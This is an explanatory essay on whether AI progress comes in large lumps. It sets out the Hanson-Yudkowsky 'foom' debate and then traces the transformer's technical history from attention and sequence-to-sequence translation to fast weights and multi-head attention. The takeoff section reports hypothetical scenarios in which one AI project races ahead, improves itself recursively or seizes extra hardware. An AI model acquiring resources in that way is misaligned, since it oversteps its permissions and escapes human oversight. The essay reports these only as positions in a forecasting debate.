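# The transformer as a test of whether AI progress comes in large lumps

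## What a lumpy insight is, and three ways to test for one

The transformer is a design for neural networks, the trainable programs behind most current AI. Researchers at Google published it in June 2017, in a paper on machine translation. Earlier designs worked through a sentence one word at a time. The transformer instead lets every position in a text draw directly on the other positions, through a weighted average called attention. Most large language models since then have used it or a close variant.

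People who argue about the future of AI keep returning to this paper because they disagree about how suddenly very capable systems will arrive. Progress is lumpy if a few large innovations account for most of the gain, and granular if many small ones do. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If progress is lumpy, the takeoff could be abrupt, and one group could have the decisive idea before anyone else. Rival groups should stay closer together if progress is granular, and the rest of the world should get more warning.

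The transformer is the usual example of a lump because it has a date, a single paper and an idea that fits on a blackboard. It also became the dominant design. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong that scores old predictions, describes a field that has settled on neural networks and, to a very great degree, on transformers. One commenter there calls the key insight "super simple". Another guesses that researchers in 2008, given the 2017 paper and a few later ones, would have got pretty far on the hardware of the day. The same discussion also mentions a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that gives the opposite impression. He described the company's model GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways.

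### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, drew the link between lumpiness and takeoff. He was asking how one AI project could pull far ahead of all the others. The main reason he could find, in a passage that the personal wiki page *Lumpiness* preserves, was that AI progress might come in unusually few and unusually large packages. A team that found one of them "might jump way ahead of the other teams". Take away the large packages and the main reason to expect a runaway leader goes too. (That falls short of a proof that no other reason exists, and Yudkowsky, as it happens, had others.)

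Lumpiness also affects how much warning there is. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson takes the case where human-level AI needs one discovery and the average wait is two centuries. The chance of the discovery coming in any given year, including the next, is then about 1 in 200, which is high enough to justify preparing now. With many small steps, the surprises average out, and the total might come in 10% early or 10% late. If human-level AI takes N independent discoveries, each with the same random waiting time, and the total averages 200 years, then the standard deviation of the total is 200/√N years. That is 200 years for one discovery and 20 years, or 10% of the average, for a hundred.

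Most of Hanson's evidence that progress comes mainly in small steps is from outside AI. He cites the general literature on innovation and a record of the best locomotive in service at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. He adds that big ideas usually need many small complementary ones before they work, which makes progress smoother still. He accepted that AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind lab, was a lump, but thought it no larger than those of the previous seventy years of computing.

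Hanson's most concrete measure is citations. If a field moved by a few giant steps, a few papers should collect most of its citations. He says this doesn't happen in any field, and that citations are about equally uneven in all of them.

The claim that all fields share one citation curve, after adjusting for how much each field cites on average, goes back to a 2008 paper by Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan tested it on a large scale in *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (2011) and concluded that it was not warranted. Many fields look fairly similar, but there are "quite some exceptions". So Hanson can rely on only a rough regularity.

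The shape of the citation distribution also matters. Kaube (2011) found that a lognormal distribution fits reasonably well-cited papers, meaning that the logarithm of their citation counts follows a bell curve, with a variance of about 1.3. In such a distribution, the top 1% of papers hold about 12% of the citations, and the top 10% hold about 44%. The 12% figure fits Hanson's picture of lots of little things, but the 44% figure fits it less well. *Lumpiness* reasonably asks why such an uneven distribution doesn't already count as lumpy. The wiki suggests that Hanson may mean only that an unusually lumpy field should have unusually uneven citations.

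That is probably the best reading, but Hanson himself has conceded a point that complicates it. He told AI Impacts that fields might differ in lumpiness "in some more fundamental sense" and still look alike when measured by citations. If so, we can't use citations to tell a lumpy field from a granular one. Citations also leave out whatever a company keeps secret. The citation evidence is a fair reason to start out expecting granular progress, but a poor way to judge any particular invention.

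### What Yudkowsky expected in 2008

Hanson had developed much of this against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a fast, local jump in capability, in which one system improves itself until it far surpasses everything else. The dispute was already ten years old in 2008. In a September 1998 message to the Extropians mailing list, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky gave general relativity as an example of an insight that fits in two sentences but takes years to understand, and denied that it was a collection of small ones. He accepted that small insights matter but said that big ones do too.

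The 2008 posts apply this to AI. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and that architecture is "mostly about deep insights". His main example was the Bayes net, a way to represent which things cause which. Hanson distinguished architecture, meaning a system's most important and least modular features, from content, the many small modular pieces that a system accumulates. He thought content mattered more. In the AI research he had seen, people kept rearranging a few old architectural ideas in systems that had too little content.

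Hanson's favourite case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had the key insights decades early and meant to use his tools to build better tools. His team nonetheless lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights on top of the few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users. Yudkowsky instead attributed Engelbart's failure chiefly to a weak feedback loop, because better tools did not give the team better brains.

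Hanson also estimated how much improvement the opposing view would require. Twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness and so helping it find the next, would make the system about a million times more effective, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough. Elsewhere in the debate he put the capacity of the whole world at about ten orders of magnitude above one person's, so even a system that started level with a human would need about 33 doublings to match it. He saw no evidence for so many powerful insights so close together. When he asked how often such insights turn up, Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from how soon a group of a given size will find them.

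Large insights were only part of Yudkowsky's case. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) listed several ways in which capability could leap. A mind might cross a threshold, as human ancestors perhaps did. It might seize a great deal of extra hardware. Or AI theory might catch up with computers that were already far faster than anyone knew how to use. He gave most weight to recursion, in which a system does the research that improves it. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* attributed the gap between chimpanzee and human brains to "a whole bag of design improvements", so that jump had no single large idea behind it.

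Human researchers invented the transformer and improved it in the years that followed, so its early history can't confirm or refute the argument from recursion. It does bear on the narrower claim about architecture, that single ideas of great power exist and that whoever finds one gains a large lead over everyone else.

### A large idea and a large lead

That narrower claim has two parts, and people use "lumpy" for both. They may mean that an innovation is large compared with others in its field, or that it gives the team that finds it a lead. Hanson's argument depends on getting from the first to the second, but a large innovation may not give its finders a lead.

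His own list of what makes competitors unequal shows how. In one of the 2008 posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he imagines several firms building the next lawnmower or mobile phone. "Lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices, widens the gaps between firms. "Info leaks", where rivals learn what the leader did and copy it, narrow those gaps, and shared standards make the leaks more useful. Because lumpiness and leaks are separate factors, inventors who publish a huge idea may gain almost no lead, while a laboratory with no large idea may lead for years because it has many small secrets and a bigger budget for chips.

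Yudkowsky expected leaks to matter little because the AI projects of 2008 had nothing in common, so an improvement to one system would be hard to transfer to another. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin with many different styles and then converge, which makes sharing easier. The transformer is hard to place in this debate because it is both the standard candidate for a lump and the design on which the field converged.

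Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, also separates lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks. Tasks are lumpy if one big system does a wide range of work more efficiently than many narrow services could. That sense of the word isn't used here, because it concerns how people will divide up AI's work rather than the size of a discovery.

Granular research doesn't guarantee smooth results either. *Lumpiness* suggests that many small insights may accumulate with little visible effect until the last one makes the system work. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives an example with made-up numbers, in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 yields a minor journal paper, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of progress is the same. So a sudden jump in visible results is weak evidence of a large insight.

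Three tests get at these things separately.

One test is to date each part of the transformer to see how much was new at once. If the parts were already in use in 2016 and each had already delivered its share of the benefit, then the progress was spread over the years before June 2017 rather than arriving in one lump. But if the old parts did little until someone combined them, the combination was the insight.

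One test is how long the advantage stayed with one laboratory. This requires knowing when Google had a working transformer, when others had one, and who built the best systems in between. The importance of a lead depends on how long a takeoff lasts. Yudkowsky had in mind weeks or hours, though he said his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. A six-month lead would be decisive in a takeoff of weeks or hours, but might not be in one that took two years.

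Language models improved enormously after 2017, but over the same years laboratories also spent far more on computing, gathered more text and made many smaller refinements. The transformer's share of the progress is the part that would be missing if researchers had kept the older design and done everything else. Nobody can observe that alternative, so estimates have to come from experiments that train old and new designs side by side and compare them in a common unit.

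### The unit of measurement

A neural language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The model's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and there are often billions of them. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters so that the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a large amount of text.

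Before 2017 the usual choice for this job was a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. Its memory is a list of numbers that it recomputes at each step from the previous memory and the new token. Plain recurrent networks tend to lose information from much earlier in the sequence. The standard remedy was the LSTM, short for long short-term memory, which adds gates, learned values between 0 and 1 that set how much of each stored number to keep, how much new information to write in and how much to pass on. In both kinds of network, each step can't begin until the previous one has finished.

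Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the true next token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, and the model's loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the true token a probability of one tenth would have a loss of about 2.3. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In this example it is 10, the same as for a uniform guess among ten tokens. Lower loss and lower perplexity both mean better predictions.

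A scaling law is a curve, fitted to many training runs, that shows how loss falls as compute, parameters or data grow. For compute C a typical form is

L(C) = E + a·C^(−α)

where E is the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is never wholly predictable. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest shrinks, and a sets the starting height.

If an old method A reaches a certain loss with compute C, and a new method A′ reaches the same loss with compute C/f(C), then the compute-equivalent gain of A′ over A is f(C). A gain of 10 means that the old method needs ten times as much compute to reach the same loss. Earlier work treated the gain as a single multiplier. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treated it as a function of compute, and their experiments include an example of a constant gain and one of a gain that changes with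 compute.

Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into parameter changes, gave a roughly constant gain. Switching from an older optimizer, SGD, to a newer one, Adam, saved about the same fraction of compute at every size tested, and the gain stayed below twofold. The gain from switching from LSTM to transformer grew from about 8 times to 29 times as the target loss was lowered.

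The scaling law shows where the difference comes from. Let the old method follow E + a·C^(−α) and the new one E + b·C^(−β), with the same E. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the gain gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents match, the power of C is zero and f is a constant, so the new method shifts the curve without changing its slope. If β is larger than α, the gain grows without limit as compute increases, provided the fitted curves hold. With invented values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.06, the gain grows tenfold for every millionfold increase in compute.

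Gains of this sort multiply, so shares of progress are best measured in logarithms. If methods improved 1,000-fold in total, 100-fold from one idea and 10-fold from everything else, the one idea accounts for two thirds of the progress, since 100 is 10² and 1,000 is 10³. This calculation is simple when f is constant, but when f grows with compute, the idea's share depends on the compute budget used to measure it. A laboratory that compared the two methods again after years of rising budgets would find a larger gain, even if the design had not changed.

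## Before 2017: attention and sequence-to-sequence models

The transformer came out of a few years of active research on neural machine translation, which took off in 2014. Until then, the best translation systems were phrase-based. They assembled a translation from a large table of phrase pairs, using many components that engineers tuned separately. Researchers mostly compared systems by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a machine's translation shares with a human one.

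### A whole sentence in one list of numbers

Translation is awkward for a neural network because the output can differ from the input in length and word order. The encoder-decoder handles this with two recurrent networks. The encoder processes the source sentence word by word and ends with a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the whole sentence. The decoder starts from that list and produces the translation word by word. Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues described the design in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (June 2014) and used it to score candidate phrases for a conventional translation system. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (September 2014), Sutskever, Vinyals and Le used it to translate whole sentences directly.

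"Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" (2014) used LSTMs with four layers of 1,000 cells each for both the encoder and the decoder. The encoder represented every sentence, regardless of length, with 8,000 numbers. The training data was 12 million pairs of English and French sentences. An ensemble of five such networks scored 34.8 BLEU, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based system. This was the first time a purely neural system had beaten a phrase-based one on a large translation test, although the best conventional entry that year scored 37.0.

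A good part of the result came from feeding the source sentences in backwards while leaving the translations in their normal order. This change alone raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6. Sutskever and colleagues guessed that reversal made it easier for training to get started because it put the first words of the source right next to the first words of the translation, but they admitted they had no complete explanation. They had expected reversal to hurt the later parts of sentences, but the network translated long sentences well.

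The design left two problems. The list of numbers stayed the same size however much the sentence contained, and the computation was slow because the model had to process words in order, one at a time. The team used a machine with eight GPUs (chips that do many arithmetic operations at once). Each LSTM layer ran on its own chip, and the remaining chips shared the work of choosing each output word. Together, the eight chips ran only 3.7 times as fast as one, and training took about ten days.

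### How attention works

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014), which appeared in the same month, replaced the fixed list with an encoder that keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for every source word. Two recurrent networks run over the sentence, one forwards and one backwards, and their joined memories at word j form the vector hⱼ, which describes word j and its surroundings.

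Before the decoder produces word i of the translation, it gives every source word a score:

eᵢⱼ = v · tanh(A·sᵢ₋₁ + B·hⱼ)

Here sᵢ₋₁ is the decoder's current memory, tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, and training sets the values of v, A and B. A high score means that source word j matters for the next word of the translation. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

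wᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

The weighted average of the source vectors is the context vector, which the decoder uses to update its memory and choose the word:

cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·hⱼ

If a source sentence had three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Nobody has to label which words correspond, because every step is smooth and the usual training procedure can adjust the scoring function along with the rest of the network.

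The averaging is useful in itself. The French for "the man" is "l'homme", and the right form of "the" depends on the noun that follows. When the trained network produced "l'", it put weight on both "the" and "man", whereas a strict word-to-word matching would have ignored "man".

Bahdanau and colleagues compared this with a plain encoder-decoder on the same English-French data. Both networks had 1,000 units in each recurrent part and trained for about 110 hours on the same model of GPU. The plain network scored 17.8 BLEU and the one with attention 26.8. The plain network's score fell sharply as sentences got longer, while the other's did not fall even at 50 words or more. In one long test sentence, a doctor admits patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The network with attention translated the whole sentence correctly, but the plain network's French translation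 went wrong about halfway through and said that the decision depended on his state of health.

Nine points is a lot for one idea, but the comparison probably overstates the gain a little. The plain network was given source sentences in normal order, and Sutskever and colleagues had gained nearly five points just by reversing them. Their best single LSTM, which had no attention, scored 30.6 on the same test set, above the 28.5 that Bahdanau's network reached after longer training. That LSTM was also much larger and had a larger vocabulary, so this isn't a fair comparison either. Attention was clearly a large step, but in 2014 it was one of several ways to get good translations of long sentences.

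Bahdanau's attention mechanism wasn't entirely new. In 2013 Alex Graves built a network that generated handwriting and used a similar weighting to keep track of which letter it was writing. His weights could only move forwards along the text, which works for handwriting but is a severe limit for translation, where word order changes. Bahdanau later called attention "a nearly obvious idea that was waiting for GPUs to be fast enough", according to *Pandemonium*, a history of the transformer. The remark fits a field in which several people were close to the same idea, though inventors do often find their ideas obvious afterwards.

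Attention also added computation, since the network had to compute a score for every pair of source and target words. Bahdanau and colleagues thought this was not a serious problem for sentences of 15 to 40 words, but that it might limit the method's use in other tasks. The encoder and decoder were also still recurrent, so attention did not remove the need to process words one after another.

### Attention inside a single text

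In translation, attention connects two texts. Over the next two and a half years several groups applied it within one.

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, described a network that answers questions about very short stories, such as where the apple is after Sam picks it up, walks into the bedroom and drops it. The network stores each sentence i as two vectors, mᵢ for matching and cᵢ for content. It compares the question vector u with each mᵢ by a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Softmax turns these scores into weights, and the weighted average of the cᵢ is added to u. The network then repeats the process with the new u. On questions that need two facts, the error rate was 62% with one pass and 16% with two. The transformer's queries, keys and values correspond closely to u, m and c. But only the question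 vector changed from pass to pass, so the vectors for one stored sentence could not take in information from the others.

In January 2016, *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* (Cheng, Dong and Lapata) put attention inside an LSTM. The network keeps a separate memory for every earlier word, scores each against the new word, and uses the weighted average where an ordinary LSTM would use only the previous memory. This is self-attention, though each word attends only to earlier ones. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of about a million words, perplexity fell from 115 for an LSTM to 108, a drop in loss of about 0.06. With three layers it reached 102, against 107 for the best of the improved LSTMs in the comparison. The network still had to process the text in order, because each round of scoring used the result of the previous one.

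Five months later, at Google, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) used no recurrence in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, if Bob can't sleep because of thunder and lightning, we can easily see that "Bob is awake" follows by matching "cannot sleep" with "awake", without any deep analysis. So the network matches every word of one sentence with every word of the other, using dot products and softmax. It then compares the matched pieces with small feed-forward networks, which are ordinary layers with no memory, and adds up the results. The network can process all the words at once.

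This simple network classified 86.3% of the test pairs correctly with 382,000 parameters, while the LSTM of Cheng and colleagues used 3.4 million to get the same score. An optional first step, which let each word attend to the other words in its own sentence and adjusted for distance, raised the score to 86.8%. Both versions were weak on word order and wrongly classified "A band playing with fans watching" as implying "A band watches the fans play", although the more complex networks in the comparison made the same mistake. The system also only sorted sentence pairs into three classes and did not generate text, and its designers qualified their claim about the power of pairwise comparison with "at least for this task".

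Jakob Uszkoreit worked on both the 2016 classifier and the transformer, the 2017 translation model. A footnote in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) credits him with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention and starting the effort to test the idea.

*A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, March 2017) describes a way to represent a sentence of any length as a fixed-size block of numbers. The model ran an LSTM over the sentence in both directions, then took several weighted averages of the results, each with its own set of weights, so that different averages could pick out different aspects of the sentence. A penalty during training discouraged the sets from settling on the same words. The model predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews with 64.2% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for an LSTM that kept only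 the largest value at each place in the vector. The several sets of weights look like a forerunner of the transformer's multiple attention heads, but Lin and colleagues computed one summary of the sentence, whereas a transformer computes a new vector for every position, with weights that depend on that position.

Before June 2017, self-attention was mostly an addition to other models, and its measured benefits were small: half a percentage point in one case, two points in another, and a few points of perplexity in a third. A reader of these papers in 2016 would have had some reason to think self-attention useful, but it would have been bold to predict that it could replace everything around it.

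### Getting rid of recurrence

A separate group of researchers was working on the delays caused by recurrent networks processing words one at a time. A GPU is fast when it can do thousands of independent calculations at once, but each step in a recurrent network depends on the result of the previous one. A related difficulty is that information can be lost between distant words. If two words are thirty places apart, information has to be preserved through thirty steps to get from one to the other, and so do the training signals on their way back.

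Convolutional networks avoid the waiting. Each layer computes new vectors for all positions at the same time, each from a small window of neighbouring positions. Stacking layers widens the range of words that can affect each position. *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues, October 2016) presented ByteNet, a translator built this way. Its design goals were running time proportional to sentence length, computation in parallel along the sentence, a representation that grows with the sentence, and short paths between distant words. Apart from the running time, which in self-attention grows with the square of the length, these goals fairly describe much of what the transformer's designers wanted eight months later.

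ByteNet doubles the spacing between the positions in its window from one layer to the next, up to 16, so a moderate number of layers covers a long stretch of text. It has no attention, and its decoder sits directly on top of the encoder, position by position, with room for a German translation 1.2 times as long as the English source. Working letter by letter, it scored 23.75 BLEU on English-German translation. GNMT, Google's large LSTM translator with attention, had scored 22.6 with letters and 24.6 with word fragments.

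Gehring, Auli and colleagues at Facebook came closer still with *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, published in May 2017, a month before the transformer. Their translation model has convolutional layers in both the encoder and decoder, and every decoder layer has a separate attention step that uses dot products as scores. Convolutions don't encode a word's absolute position in the sentence, so the model adds a learned position vector to each word vector. Training processes all the words of a sentence in parallel.

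Gehring and colleagues' system beat GNMT on both standard tests, by 25.2 to 24.6 BLEU on English-German and by 40.5 to 39.9 on English-French. It translated about nine times as fast, on an older GPU than the one used for GNMT. Training the French system took eight GPUs about 37 days, which they put at half the GPU time of a basic GNMT. They also removed parts of a smaller system, with five decoder layers, to see what each contributed. Keeping attention only in the first decoder layer, rather than in all five, raised perplexity from 6.65 to 7.15. The four extra attention steps slowed training by only 4%. Removing the position vectors lowered the score by half a BLEU point.

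So a rival laboratory already had a translation model with no recurrence, fully parallel training and attention in many layers, but it lacked self-attention. Its attention ran from the translation to the source, and words within the same language still affected each other only through windows of nearby words. The French decoder could use at most 25 words of its own output.

Convolutional systems had not replaced recurrent ones either. The best single-system score on English-German that Gehring and colleagues cite is 26.0, from an LSTM with a large pool of specialised sub-networks, only a few of which run on any given word. Noam Shazeer, who later co-wrote the transformer paper, was the lead author of the paper on that LSTM. In May 2017 an informed observer could reasonably have bet on convolutions or on bigger recurrent networks.

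### Parts from elsewhere

Other components came from outside translation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that the layer computes x + f(x). This gives training signals a direct route through a deep stack, and each layer only has to learn a correction. *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier's commentary on disputes over who invented what, dates the two best-known forms of the idea, Highway Networks and ResNet, to May and December 2015, and traces the underlying trick to a diploma thesis that Sepp Hochreiter submitted in June 1991. In March 2015, memory networks also added each pass's output to its input.

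Layer normalization, which Jimmy Lei Ba, Jamie Ryan Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2016, rescales the numbers in each vector so that their average and spread stay steady from layer to layer. ByteNet used both techniques.

Vaswani and colleagues borrowed much more from earlier work, and they acknowledge this in their paper. They used the Adam optimizer and existing methods for splitting words into fragments. They also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them, and label smoothing, which trains a network to make slightly less confident predictions. Even their scoring formula was the existing dot-product attention with one added scaling factor. None of these parts is specific to the transformer, and an LSTM could have used most of them.

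### Schmidhuber's fast weights

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, argues that he published the core of the transformer's design in 1991. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, state the argument precisely enough to check.

The weights of an ordinary network stop changing once training ends. In Schmidhuber's system, one network goes on rewriting the weights of another while the input comes in. At each step the "slow" network turns the input x into two vectors, which in today's terms are a key k and a value v. It multiplies every number in one by every number in the other and adds the resulting table to the "fast" weights F, which act as a short-term memory. Leaving out one detail, the update and the output are

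Fᵢ = Fᵢ₋₁ + vᵢkᵢᵀ and yᵢ = Fᵢxᵢ

In a transformer that generates text, each position i also has a query qᵢ. The output at position i is an average of the values so far, with weights that come from applying softmax to the dot products kⱼ·qᵢ. Without the softmax, the output is

yᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ·qᵢ) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ)qᵢ = Fᵢqᵢ

The first expression compares the query with every key so far. The last applies a single table built up along the way. They are equal because it doesn't matter which multiplication is done first. Schmidhuber is an interested party, but the two-line algebra is correct.

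This is a narrower result than "the transformer dates from 1991". The original system had no separate query and applied the fast weights to the input itself. It also passed the table through a further function after each update. The larger difference is that it had no softmax. Without softmax, the memory is a table of fixed size, however long the text gets. If the keys have 64 numbers each, at most 64 of them can be fully distinct from one another, and after that the stored values start to interfere with one another. Schlag and colleagues tested this by having networks store random pairs and then retrieve one of them. Attention without the true softmax began to make errors at about 60 pairs, while standard attention did so at about 500.

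On real text the gap is smaller. Transformers of about 40 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles, reached a perplexity of 34.1 with standard attention and 38.3 with a linear version that replaces the softmax with a function the table can handle. On English-German translation, standard attention scored 27.7 BLEU and the linear version 26.8. An improved rule, which corrects old entries in the table instead of only adding new ones, closed about two thirds of the perplexity gap.

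These results only partly support Schmidhuber's case. A relative of his 1991 mechanism comes within a BLEU point of the standard transformer, so the mechanism was a serious one. But it does so inside a 2017 transformer, with stacked layers, feed-forward networks and residual connections, and on 2021 hardware. Credit for the basic operation can also go to work done before 1991. Schlag and colleagues list memories built from the same kind of product since the early 1960s. They say Schmidhuber's network was new because it learned what to store, while earlier ones followed fixed rules.

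"Attention Is All You Need" discusses convolutional translators, self-attention and memory networks in its section on earlier work, but doesn't mention fast weights. Who deserves the credit matters less for the question of lumpiness than the fact that something so close to the transformer's central formula was in print for 26 years without transforming the field. Hanson made much the same point about Engelbart's early insights. Someone who favours large insights can answer that the large step was seeing what could be built from the formula alone, rather than the formula itself.

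### What existed by May 2017

| Ingredient | Earlier work | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Learned keys and values combined in a short-term memory | Schmidhuber's fast weights | 1991 |
| Encoder-decoder for whole sentences | Sutskever and colleagues | September 2014 |
| Attention from the translation to the source | Bahdanau and colleagues | September 2014 |
| Dot-product scores, separate vectors for matching and content, repeated passes | Sukhbaatar and colleagues | March 2015 |
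| Residual connections in very deep networks | ResNet | December 2015 |
| Self-attention inside a recurrent network | Cheng and colleagues | January 2016 |
| Self-attention and feed-forward layers without recurrence, in a classifier | Parikh and colleagues | June 2016 |
| Layer normalization | Ba, Kiros and Hinton | 2016 |
| Translator trained in parallel along the sentence | Kalchbrenner and colleagues | October 2016 |
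| Several sets of attention weights over one sentence | Lin and colleagues | March 2017 |
| Parallel translator with position vectors and attention in every decoder layer | Gehring and colleagues | May 2017 |

The dates favour the granular view, since almost every row falls within three years and the rows come from many different groups. The evidence from the benefits is more mixed. Attention between two texts had already shown most of its worth in 2014, and parallel training had done so by May 2017, so neither counts towards a lump in June. Self-attention could count, because it already existed but had brought very little benefit.

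None of these systems could write a sentence using self-attention in place of both recurrence and convolution, and Vaswani and colleagues claim to be the first to have turned one sequence into another that way. The earlier systems also didn't stack many layers of self-attention and feed-forward networks, which repeatedly revise each word's vector using all the others. The scaling factor for the dot products, the particular form of multi-head attention and the position code made of sine waves were also new in June 2017.

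## 2017 and 2018: what the transformer added and which parts mattered

### How the transformer works

The transformer keeps the encoder and decoder of earlier translators, but Vaswani and colleagues changed what goes on inside the two halves.

Each token starts as a learned vector of 512 numbers. A self-attention layer multiplies this vector by three learned matrices (tables of numbers) to get a query, a key and a value. For each position, the layer compares the query with the keys at every position, turns the results into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values. It uses this average to help compute the position's new vector.

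*Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), Google's announcement of the design, illustrates self-attention with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". The word "river" shows which kind of bank is meant. When interpreting "bank", self-attention can give "river" a large weight in a single step, however many words separate the two.

If the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the positions, and d is the number of entries in each key, the whole operation is

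Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

Suppose a text has three tokens with keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so d = 2, and one position has the query (1, 1). The dot products are 1, 1 and 2. Dividing by √2 gives about 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. If the three values are (4, 0), (0, 8) and (2, 2), the output is about (2, 3).

Dividing by √d is meant to keep training from stalling. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues used d = 64, which gives a standard deviation of 8. A gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight about 3,000 times the other. Nearly all the weight then goes to one token, small changes in the scores hardly affect the output, and training gets almost no signal about which way to adjust them. Dividing the scores by 8 reduces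 the gap to 1 and the ratio to about 2.7. Vaswani and colleagues suspected this problem was why unscaled dot products had done worse than Bahdanau's scoring formula when the vectors were long.

A single weighted average can also blur information that should stay separate. Each layer therefore runs eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and uses queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. The layer joins the eight outputs into one vector of 512 numbers and multiplies it by another matrix. Eight small heads take about as much computation as one full-sized head.

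Nothing described so far depends on word order. If someone shuffled the source sentence, every word would get the same new vector as before. To fix this, the model adds a position vector to each token's starting vector. The entries of the position vector are sines and cosines of the position number, with wavelengths from about 6 to about 63,000 tokens.

After attention comes a small feed-forward network, which treats each position separately. It expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces the negative ones with zero, and reduces the result to 512 again:

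FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Each of these steps has a residual connection around it, followed by layer normalization, so a step with input x outputs LayerNorm(x + step(x)). An encoder layer consists of one attention step and one feed-forward step, and the encoder has six such layers, each with its own parameters.

The decoder also has six layers, each with an additional attention step. In that step, the queries come from the translation so far and the keys and values come from the encoder, much as in Bahdanau's system. The decoder's self-attention must not use words that come later in the translation, so the model sets their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. This mask allows training to process every word of a known translation at once, but a trained transformer still has to write a new translation one word at a time.

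Attention holds less than a third of the parameters in the base model, the smaller of the two published models. Of its 65 million parameters, about 19 million are in the attention steps and about 25 million are in the feed-forward steps. Most of the rest are the starting vectors for the vocabulary.

### Why removing recurrence suits parallel chips

Vaswani and colleagues compared three kinds of layer by the amount of arithmetic, the number of steps that must run in sequence, and the longest path information must travel between two positions. The table leaves out constant factors and uses n for the number of tokens, D for the length of each vector, and k for the width of a convolution's window.

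| Layer | Arithmetic | Steps in sequence | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n²·D | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | n·D² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k·n·D² | 1 | log n to base k, if the windows are spaced out |

For a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, the formulas give about 1.3 million operations for self-attention and 13 million for a recurrent layer. The two are equal at 512 tokens, and beyond that self-attention needs more. Most of the tenfold difference on short sentences disappears when the count includes computing the queries, keys and values and the feed-forward step that follows self-attention. Each of these takes on the order of n·D² operations, like the recurrent layer.

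The number of sequential steps matters more. A recurrent layer needs 50 of them for 50 tokens, whereas a self-attention layer processes all the tokens together in a few large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do efficiently.

*The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018) gives an idea of the size of this effect. It compared a large transformer with a recurrent translator of almost the same size, about 375 million parameters each. The transformer needed slightly more arithmetic for one pass over a sentence pair, 31 billion operations against 28 billion. Yet each GPU trained on 50 sentence pairs per second with the transformer and 30 with the recurrent network. The same chip therefore did nearly twice as much arithmetic per second when it ran the transformer.

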